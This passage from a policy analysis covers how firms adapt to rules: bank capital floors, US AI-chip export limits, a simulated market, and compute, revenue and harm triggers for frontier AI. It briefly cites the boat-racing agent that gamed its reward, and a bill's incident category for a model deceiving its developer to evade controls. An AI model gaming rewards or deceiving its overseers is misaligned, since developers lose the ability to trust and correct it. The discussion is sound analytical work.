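### Floors, averages and reciprocity

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights require $80 million of capital and the bank's models imply $48 million, the bank must hold $58 million, and making its models more optimistic wouldn't lower that amount.

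A bank above the floor still gains by using optimistic models. If honest models implied the same $80 million as the standard weights, the bank could understate the requirement by 17.5%, the top of the range for the German loans, and still be above the floor at $66 million. The floor therefore prevents only the largest understatements. The EU began to phase it in only in 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how banks respond. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) found that the risk-weighted and leverage ratios of large international banks were stable in June 2025, but a stable risk-weighted ratio revealed little before 2007.

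The obvious remedy for window-dressing is to average a bank's score over the year. Suppose a bank scores 135 for most of the year, the line between two surcharge bands is at 130, and the bank cuts its score to 125 for the last week. On year-end figures, it gets the lower surcharge. But its daily average would be 134.8, and to bring that down to 130 it would have to keep its score at 125 for half the year, which would mean really being a smaller bank for that time.

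The leverage ratio provides some evidence that averaging works. European banks could calculate it from their position on the last day of each quarter, while some other countries required daily averages, which give banks much less to gain from shrinking their balance sheets for a day. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Iñaki Aldasoro and others showing that European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

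The European Central Bank (2023) listed averaging as a possible fix for the G-SIB scores, and the Basel Committee consulted on it in March 2024. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the committee asked about averages of month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones. Averages over a few known dates are easier to report, but banks can still shrink their balance sheets on each of those dates.

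The Basel Committee chose reciprocity to deal with leakage across borders. Basel III lets a country add a countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement of normally up to 2.5% during a lending boom. Under reciprocity, other countries' regulators apply the buffer to their own banks' loans in that country. If Britain sets a buffer of 2% and a French bank does 40% of its lending in Britain, the French authorities require extra capital of 0.8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank's London branch then no longer has an advantage over British banks on those loans. The study of British leakage supports reciprocity but can't show how well it works, because its data end before the buffer existed. Reciprocity between bank regulators also doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks.

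Regulators are still changing many of these rules. One possible change would raise the size threshold for reporting G-SIB indicators to €350 billion, which would remove 60% of the additional banks that now have to report (Walker, 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*). Six US banks face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). The Federal Reserve is preparing to finalise its own surcharge reforms and is considering whether to adjust fixed dollar thresholds in its rules every five years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). It also voted 6–1 to average the results of its stress tests, which simulate a severe recession, over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

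The banks disagree about the surcharge formula. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase and Bank of America objected to a change in how the formula treats short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. A regulator can learn from such disputes because each bank has a reason to point out how the formula favours its rivals. AI developers' disagreement over a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could help regulators in the same way.

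### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel between the German banks and AI developers is their incentives. Both assess their own risks, and a higher estimate can cost them money. Researchers could copy the method of the German study by comparing what a developer tells a regulator about a model's abilities with what it tells customers or investors, to whom it has less reason to understate them. This comparison would be less precise, because a developer may exaggerate to customers, whereas the German banks were all estimating the same probability.

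There is much less data on AI developers than on banks. Aiyar and colleagues had 132 changes in capital requirements to study over nine years, while Epoch AI's database lists about eighteen models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Bank regulators also find out fairly soon whether a risk estimate was wrong, because some borrowers default every year. An estimate of the chance that a model will help cause mass casualties may never be tested this way, and if it is, the result will come too late to be useful.

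Bank supervisors have much better access to banks than AI regulators have to developers. Government examiners work permanently with large American banks and can demand internal records, while the American state AI laws rely mainly on developers' own documents. Similar access would help AI regulators see adaptation sooner, but German supervisors had access to the banks' models and approved them anyway.

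Bank loans, losses and capital are also all sums of money, so a regulator that finds a risk understated by €1 billion knows roughly how much protection is missing. Nobody can convert FLOP or a test score into expected harm like this. More importantly, capital absorbs losses from any cause, including causes the regulator never thought of. An AI developer can hold money to compensate victims, but that money won't stop a biological attack. An AI backstop would therefore have to prevent or limit harm directly, which is harder than requiring more capital.

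Banks typically fail because losses use up their capital or because lenders withdraw money faster than the bank can raise cash. Regulators can work backwards from these events to the figures they need to watch. But experts still disagree about how a severe AI accident would begin, so an AI regulator has less reason to be confident that it is measuring the right things.

The estimate that a third of the British policy's effect leaked away should not be applied to AI. Leakage could be smaller at first, because very few companies can train a frontier model, whereas foreign bank branches could expand at once. Over a longer period it could be larger, since techniques and published weights spread easily. It would also be less welcome than the foreign loans for Canary Wharf, because a dangerous model can do harm across borders.

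## Can a regulator keep up by revising the rule?

When firms adapt to a rule, the regulator can rewrite it, as bank regulators have often done. The longest record of this in AI comes from American limits on selling AI chips to China, which the government has revised several times since 2022. The limits apply to chipmakers, not AI developers, but chip specifications are public, so anyone can compare each new chip with the rule it had to meet. Outsiders can't do the same with developers' compute totals, which are secret.

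### Chips designed to meet the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the first limits in October 2022. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, surveillance and military AI. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once:

- The first was for processing power, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip does each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.
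- The second was for the transfer rate, or how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), exactly the A100's rate. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so a slow connection holds all of them back.

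Nvidia only had to get below one of these limits. About a month later it introduced the A800, an A100 with a lower transfer rate, and then made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes both as legal circumvention. According to Allen (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s.

BIS revised the limits in October 2023. National Law Review explains that BIS removed the transfer-rate limit, so a slower connection no longer exempted a chip. BIS kept the TPP limit and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A law firm's note, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, says BIS added the density limit to stop companies from combining many small chips to do the work of one restricted chip. BIS also began requiring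 exporters to give notice before selling chips somewhat below the main limits. Export Compliance Daily reports that this lower tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for a chip with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below both tiers. It has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 but does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications within a month of the new limits and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

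| Limit | Chip | Chip's figures | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s | A800 | TPP 4,992; 400 GB/s | A third of the A100's transfer rate | All its processing power |
| October 2022: same limits | H800 | TPP about 15,800; 300 or 400 GB/s (sources differ) | More than half of the H100's transfer rate | Its processing power for AI |
| October 2023: TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20 | TPP 2,368; density 2.9 | 85% of the H100's processing power | The H100's full transfer rate, 900 GB/s, with faster memory |
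| January 2026: TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | TPP about 15,800; 4,800 GB/s | Nothing | Everything |

The 2023 revision did a good deal to limit training. It takes almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100, so training a large model on them is slow and expensive, whereas a skilled team could work around most of the H800's limits. But once BIS stopped limiting the transfer rate, Nvidia could restore the speed it had taken out of the H800. The H20 also reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, about a fifth faster than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a chip runs a finished model, especially one that writes out long chains of reasoning. The H20 therefore became more valuable from late 2024, when developers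 began selling such models. They would have done so without the export limits.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory bandwidth or transfer rate. Nvidia had a new design ready about a month after each earlier set of limits, while the government took a year to restrict the A800 and about eighteen months to restrict the H20.

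### What happened after the H20

In July 2025 the government changed direction and said it would license the H20. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its much more powerful H200 in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with better memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit.

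The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now decides case by case for chips below the limits in the last row of the table. Two conditions make it pointless to design a chip around these limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A new chip made only for China would have no American customers, so none could be shipped to China. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

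The January limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, a chip that BIS names as an example and that has a TPP of about 20,900. The regulator apparently fitted the limits to the chip, so a researcher looking for bunching would find a product just below them even though no chipmaker had adapted.

Chinese policy also affected the result. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200 chips were still in Hong Kong. By then China may have been limiting its own supply more than the United States was.

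A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule will stop companies from using third countries to get around its limits on shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s. If several data centres are networked to work as one, their chips are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading its chips over several buildings.

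The law firm's note, published the day the rule took effect, advises operators with several sites to assess whether regulators would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. These steps may be ordinary good compliance, but the next adaptation would probably start with them.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The American economist Edward Kane described this kind of cycle in banking in the late 1970s. The regulator makes a rule, firms find a way around it, the regulator writes a new rule that blocks the workaround, and firms start looking for a way around the new rule. Kane called this the regulatory dialectic, after the philosophical idea that a thesis provokes an antithesis and the conflict between them leads to a synthesis.

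One of Kane's examples was the American limit on the interest that banks could pay depositors. When market rates rose far above the limit in the 1970s, fund managers offered savers money market funds, which bought short-term debt and paid close to the market rate. These funds grew from less than $10 billion in 1977 to more than $180 billion in 1981. By then, Congress had decided to phase out the limit. So the cycle can also end with the regulator abandoning the rule. The decision to license the H200 after years of tightening was at least a step towards that.

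Kane thought that firms usually adapt faster than regulators do. Suppose a firm needs *a* months to get around each new rule and the regulator needs *r* months to replace it. Each rule then works as intended for only a/r of the time. If the firm needs three months and the regulator twelve, the rule works for a quarter of the time. Halving the regulator's delay would raise that to half. The chip limits worked better than this calculation suggests, because even the redesigned chips lost some performance. A regulator that is always slower than firms can still make avoidance harder with each new rule.

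### Threats that a regulator may not carry out

A fast regulator might prevent the redesign. Suppose redesigning a chip costs a chipmaker $300 million, and the new chip earns $100 million a month. The firm has nothing to gain if it expects a ban within three months, but it stands to gain $900 million if it expects to sell the chip for a year.

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, seems to have had quick revision in mind in December 2023. CSIS quotes her warning that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day". The H20's specifications had been public for several weeks by then, but the government took another sixteen months to restrict the chip.

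The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why such threats are hard to believe. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it won't pay for flood defences there. People who believe this won't build. But once there are houses, the government will want to protect them, so people who foresee that will build anyway. More generally, a government's best initial plan takes account of how later policy affects people's early decisions. Once people have made those decisions, the government no longer has that reason to keep to the plan.

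A ban on a redesigned chip raises the same problem. Suppose the government rates the harm from selling the chip at 5 and the harm from banning it at 6, because a ban would hurt an American company and might send its customers to Chinese chipmakers. Once the chip is ready, the government will allow it and accept the harm of 5. If the government could have committed to a ban beforehand, the firm would not have designed the chip, and the government would have avoided both harms. A late ban can be expensive. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and the government reversed its decision three months later.

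That reversal doesn't prove that Kydland and Prescott's explanation applies here. A new administration had taken office since Raimondo's warning, and its officials argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the cause made little difference to Nvidia, which only needed to judge how long it could expect to sell a chip when deciding whether to design it for the limit.

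### Why firms might hide good results

Regulators who revise a standard often look at what firms achieved under the old one. This gives firms a reason to do less, or to hide some of what they can do, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet planners set each factory's target partly by its past output, so a manager who beat the target one year faced a harder one the next. Joseph Berliner, who studied the accounts of former Soviet managers in the 1950s, found that managers routinely held output back.

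Martin Weitzman worked out its size in 1980. Suppose a firm earns a reward b for each unit by which it beats a standard, and at each review the regulator raises the standard by a share λ of the margin. An extra unit of performance earns b now but makes the next standards harder to beat. If i is the interest rate from one review to the next, the firm keeps only

b × i / (i + λ)

With yearly reviews, an interest rate of 10% and λ of 0.5, the firm keeps about 17% of the reward. If the reviews are five years apart, interest compounds to 61% between them and the firm keeps 55%. So the more often the regulator reviews the standard, the less a firm gains by showing what is possible.

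California got around this when it regulated car exhaust. Under a 1960 law, new cars had to have exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two devices. The carmakers knew most about engines, but developing a device that worked would only have brought them a new duty to fit it. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent parts companies, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own controls to their 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the technology, and they settled without admitting it.

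A rule that required AI developers to block a certain share of requests for help with biological weapons could have the same effect. A developer whose filter was much better than the rule required might keep quiet about it, unless customers or the press gave it a reason to publicize it. Nobody has documented this in AI. Anthropic recently did roughly the opposite, revealing how little compute it needs while asking for a lower compute threshold. If the problem did arise, an AI regulator could try to learn what is possible from rivals, suppliers and academic researchers, as California did.

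### A simulated market

No country has tried several ways of revising the same AI rule side by side, so *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) compares them in a simulated market. It mainly examines rules precise enough for a computer to check. Such rules make it easier for firms to comply, but also to find the limits of what is allowed.

The simulated market has 80 firms. Each firm's conduct has a risk level, and the rule sets a maximum, initially 0.58. A law-abiding firm counts as near the line if its risk level is within 0.045 of the maximum. In each of 240 periods, every firm chooses one of seven strategies, which range from doing far more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Consumers choose between firms based on price, quality, reputation and the risk they perceive.

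Firms learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each firm keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of what strategy a is worth in situation s. The situation combines how close the firm seems to the line, how strict enforcement is and how much harm there has been recently. After each period the firm adjusts its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the new situation − old Q(s, a))

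α is how fast a firm learns, and γ is how much weight it gives the future. Profit is what remains after compliance costs, expected penalties and damage to the firm's reputation. Firms also copy their competitors' profitable strategies.

The simulation compared five regimes, with 30 runs of each. The figures are averages over the last 30% of each run. Churn measures how much the regulator changed the rule.

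| Regime | Share of firms near the line | Harm to consumers | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule that never changes | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rule that never changes | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated when harm or crowding near the line rises | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Machine-readable rule, changed by a regulator that also uses Q-learning | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.11 |
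| Updated machine-readable rule with randomised audits and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.20 |

Making the fixed rule machine-readable drew more firms to the line and raised harm. Ordinary updating cut that harm by only 4%, and its effect on the share of firms near the line could have been due to chance. Many firms moved to the new line. The last regime added a check on outcomes, so signs of actual harm could trigger an intervention even if a firm was on the lawful side of the line. This regime cut harm by 12% with the same expected number of audits, but the vague rule that never changed did very slightly better.

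The study states that all its parameters are invented, so these figures are not estimates of how real firms behave. Some of the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The study assumes that the most aggressive legal strategy costs a firm 0.042 and causes harm of 0.165, while ordinary compliance costs 0.145 and causes harm of 0.060. Anything that draws firms towards the legal limit will therefore tend to raise harm.

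The study also assumes that machine-readable rules not only make the line clearer but also let firms adjust faster, copy one another more and do more harm through loopholes. When the simulation changed only the precision of enforcement, the share of firms near the line was 0.376 and harm was 0.179. Clarity alone accounts for only about a fifth of the extra crowding near the line and even less of the extra harm.

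The last regime succeeded mostly because of its outcome check. In He's simulation, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the check, but only to 0.179 without the random element in audits. The check works because the regulator soon gets a noisy signal of how much harm firms are doing. A regulator of frontier AI would get such signals for common problems such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

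Enforcement in the simulation is also weak. Even in a version with high penalties, firms under the fixed machine-readable rule chose to break it openly 48.5% of the time. Those firms don't resemble the leading AI developers, which are a handful of well-known companies with legal departments. The model also leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay, which have shaped most of the real revisions so far. It shows that updating a rule doesn't necessarily reduce crowding near the line, but it can't be used to estimate how much updating would achieve in AI.

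### Who has the power to change AI rules?

In California, officials can only recommend that the legislature change the law. The Department of Technology's first annual review of SB 53 covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to Public.Law, the department must consider federal and international thresholds. It must also consider how easily and how early developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purpose.

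The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the obstacle that certainly applied in the Hugging Face case. Its evidence is also partly out of date, because the California Department of Technology considers only public input received before 1 June 2026. The breach happened the following month, and Anthropic disclosed its compute use six months later. The department can still consider these events itself, since its job under the law includes assessing recent evidence.

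The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP figure when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses, but not the Act's definition of an AI system.

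BIS has the most freedom to revise its rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its limits without prior notice or public comment, and its November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication. Yet BIS took a year to restrict the A800, which Nvidia sold openly. Legal procedure can't explain that delay. Officials had to settle on new limits and weigh the cost to American companies. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento would have to do the same before starting their own slower procedures.

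### Adaptive law and its costs

Some legal scholars want lawmakers to plan for constant revision. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues that nobody can write a lasting rule for AI because its abilities change unpredictably. The EU had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while it was still drafting the AI Act. Schrepel assessed eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria and found that they provide for reviews and data collection but seldom require anyone to respond to the results. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a review optional. Only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight laws.

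Schrepel recommends four changes:

- Lawmakers should keep basic principles in the main law and move thresholds and test methods into rules that officials can change quickly.
- Regulators should receive a continuous flow of machine-readable reports instead of yearly documents.
- National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups should be able to trigger a review when conditions set in advance are met.
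- Regulators in different fields should share what they learn.

The EU already does some of this, since the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act. It can also add high-risk uses to the Act's list and, under Article 7(3), remove a use that no longer poses significant risk if overall protection would not fall, although Schrepel says it cannot remove uses. The chip record suggests that better data would achieve less than a trigger. BIS knew about the A800 within weeks, so a rule that forced it to decide within, say, ninety days of a redesign would have shortened the delay far more than faster reporting.

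Frequent revision makes rules harder for firms to follow. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. In between, exporters couldn't be sure which of the earlier restrictions still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to issue in May 2026 to confirm that a 2023 requirement was still in force. Firms that can't keep up with the changes may refuse lawful business. Commenters on the 2022 chip limits warned of this, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

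When officials can easily change a rule, companies can more easily get it weakened. AsiaOne reports that the decision to consider licences for the H200 followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be hard to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new ones take effect only after two years.

Such a long delay would have defeated the purpose of the chip limits. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied that even six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The concern was reasonable. Allen reports that DeepSeek trained one of its models on A100s apparently stockpiled before the 2022 limits. AI developers have less to gain from advance notice of a new threshold. They could release a few models early, but SB 53's transparency duty applies to each new model, so early releases wouldn't exempt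 later ones. California can therefore give more notice than BIS could.

A legislature could also set the revisions in advance, for example by halving a compute threshold every year for five years. Developers could plan for each step, and they would gain nothing by hiding an efficient training method, because the schedule would not depend on what they revealed. Officials would not have to carry out an unpopular threat either, since the lower thresholds would already be law.

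To set the schedule, legislators would have to forecast how fast training methods improve. If progress was slower than expected, the threshold would soon cover harmless models, and if it was faster, the threshold would miss dangerous ones. Officials would need some power to depart from the schedule, and the law would have to define that power narrowly. BIS issued its limits of October 2022, October 2023 and November 2026 as interim final rules, a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

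## What should a rule be tied to?

If a threshold needs constant revision, the regulator may be measuring the wrong thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises lawmakers to make it possible to replace a metric as well as update its value. It sorts the possible triggers for regulating a developer into four groups: features of the company, such as its number of employees; the resources used to train the model, including compute; the model's test results; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. A rule can also apply only after someone is harmed, as negligence law does.

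The California report's default is to match the trigger to the purpose of the rule. Revenue suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability. It then considers how early a developer can know the figure, how consistently people can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Since developers adapt, it also matters how easily they can change the figure without changing the danger.

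| Trigger | Cost of gaming it | When it is known | Can outsiders check it? | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low just above the threshold, high far above it | Before training | Only with access to chip records | Loosely, and less so as methods improve |
| Measured capability | Low if the developer runs the tests | After training | Yes, if they can test the same model | Closely, for the abilities tested |
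| AI research spending | High, apart from accounting choices | Yearly, from the accounts | Through auditors | Loosely; misses small, efficient developers |
| Number of users | High, because users bring revenue | After release | Partly; hardly at all for published weights | Well for widespread harms, badly for rare attacks |
| Harm done | Varies; a firm can hide harm or dispute the cause | After the harm | Often | Very closely, but too late to prevent the first case |

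Outside checks matter most when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but employers judge whether their software is covered by the rule. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

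Test results reflect what lawmakers care about more closely than compute does. But they come after training, which is too late for a rule about how a developer should choose its data or guard a model during training.

The number of users is known even later. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets officials consider whether a general-purpose model has 10,000 registered business users. Companies rarely turn customers away to escape a rule, so this trigger is hard to game. It suits harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring decisions. But a biological attack needs only one user, and an internal model, like those behind the Hugging Face breach, has no customers.

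A rule based on harm can take effect sooner if it counts near misses. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, originally listed four kinds of critical safety incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, three of them required no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. SB 53 counts unauthorised access and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

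### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, with triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute. A developer would then gain nothing by stopping one training run just below a threshold or by distilling a large model into a small one, because the rule would cover the whole company, including its internal models.

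A company spending $4 billion a year on AI research would have to cut more than $3 billion to get below a $1 billion threshold. Splitting the company or relabeling the spending would be much cheaper. A draft statute by Ball makes splitting harder by treating two companies as affiliates if one controls 25% of the other's voting interests. It measures research spending using accounts kept under standard American accounting rules but leaves out general overheads, so a company could still try to move costs into that category.

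The California report warns against tying rules to general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending solves part of this problem, but it would still miss a small company that builds a powerful model cheaply. The report cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build influential models.

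### Either trigger or both?

A legislature can apply a rule to developers that cross either of two thresholds, or only to those that cross both. In the first case, a developer must get below both thresholds to escape the rule. In the second, it only has to get below whichever is cheaper to get below.

Consider six invented companies. As in the earlier example, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million and complying costs $5 million.

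| Company | Dangerous model? | Planned compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI developer | Yes | 1.3 | $4 billion |
| Well-funded newcomer | Yes | 3 | $600 million |
| Small, efficient developer | Yes | 0.4 | $300 million |
| Carmaker | No | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| Weather forecaster | No | 1.5 | $400 million |
| Start-up | No | 0.1 | $50 million |

Under a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the large developer can shrink its training run at a net loss of $4.1 million and avoid $5 million in compliance costs. The newcomer and the weather forecaster would lose more than $5 million by shrinking theirs, so they comply. If the legislature adds a second threshold of $1 billion in research spending, the results depend on how it combines the two.

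| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Newcomer | Weather forecaster |
| Research spending only | Large developer | Carmaker |
| Either | Large developer, newcomer | Carmaker, weather forecaster |
| Both | None | None |

The "either" rule covers one more dangerous developer than either trigger does alone. The large developer has no reason to shrink its run, because its research budget brings it under the rule anyway. But the rule costs two harmless companies $10 million between them.

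The legislature can reduce that cost by using the thresholds only as a first filter, as the California report suggests for compute. If every company that crosses either threshold takes a $200,000 test, and only those that fail have further duties, the two harmless companies pay $400,000 in total. The large developer expects to fail, so it has as much reason as before to avoid the rule, and the legislature still needs both thresholds.

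The small, efficient developer escapes every version of the rule. A capability test would catch it, but only if it and every similar company also had to pay for testing. The EU AI Act leaves it to the AI Office to designate such models, and a panel of scientists can alert the office to models it should consider.

SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators added the revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. But it also exempts a company that raises billions from investors and sells nothing, as a company that keeps its best models in-house might. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups. How easily developers could avoid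 such a rule would depend on how many of the thresholds they had to cross to be covered.

### Governance misspecification

A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on a proxy. LawAI borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to win the race. Instead, it scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses, often crashing and never finishing the race.

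A misspecified rule can cover too little, too much, or both. LawAI's historical cases have several different causes:

- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". A Soviet system sent missiles into an orbital path but brought them down before they had completed a full circle, so it did not break the treaty. The Soviet Union had started work on the system years earlier, so the wording failed to cover an existing project. A 1979 agreement banned such missiles by name.
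- The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 charged royalties on digital recorders, because Congress expected digital tape to become common in homes. It excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the law didn't cover it. The law was obsolete within six years.
- In 2011 Nevada defined driverless cars so broadly that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and write a narrower definition.
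- In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. It raised the threshold from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2000, as ordinary computers became faster. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many unrestricted machines together to match a restricted one, but the government kept this measure until 2006.

The Soviet missiles are the clearest case of someone exploiting a rule's wording. Nevada's problem was careless drafting. The music and computer laws failed mainly because technology changed, and compute thresholds now face a similar problem as training methods change. A regulator that assumes every failed proxy was gamed may spend its effort punishing firms when it should be choosing a better measure.

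LawAI recommends using fewer proxies where possible and, where a proxy is necessary, stating the rule's purpose in the law itself. A court can then interpret an unclear term to serve that purpose. LawAI acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether such purpose clauses work. They also can't override a term whose meaning is clear. In the MP3 case, the judges recognised that their reading would make the law largely ineffective, but followed its plain wording.

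### Precise rules and broad standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a precise rule, and "drive safely" is a broad standard. The speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but every driver and police officer knows what it means. A standard is harder to game because a court decides what it requires after seeing what the driver did.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often the law will apply. A precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it makes sense when millions of drivers face the same question every day. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and their models and methods differ and change quickly, which is a reason to use more standards than traffic law does.

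Broad language can make ordinary behaviour illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or beyond what is authorised. LawAI points out that, read literally, this made criminals of hundreds of millions of people who shared passwords or used social media at work. Prosecutors charged several defendants for breaking a website's terms or an employer's computer policy before courts narrowed the law.

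A rule could also limit the danger itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call limits on compute and capability imperfect proxies. They would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and require it to stay below a maximum. Such a limit would reward developers for choosing a safer method even if it used ten times more compute. Their example is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. They acknowledge that the estimates would be subjective. Nobody could prove that the true figure was 0.8% rather than 1.2%, so developers would have at least as much room for optimism as the German banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk of default.

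### Anti-avoidance clauses

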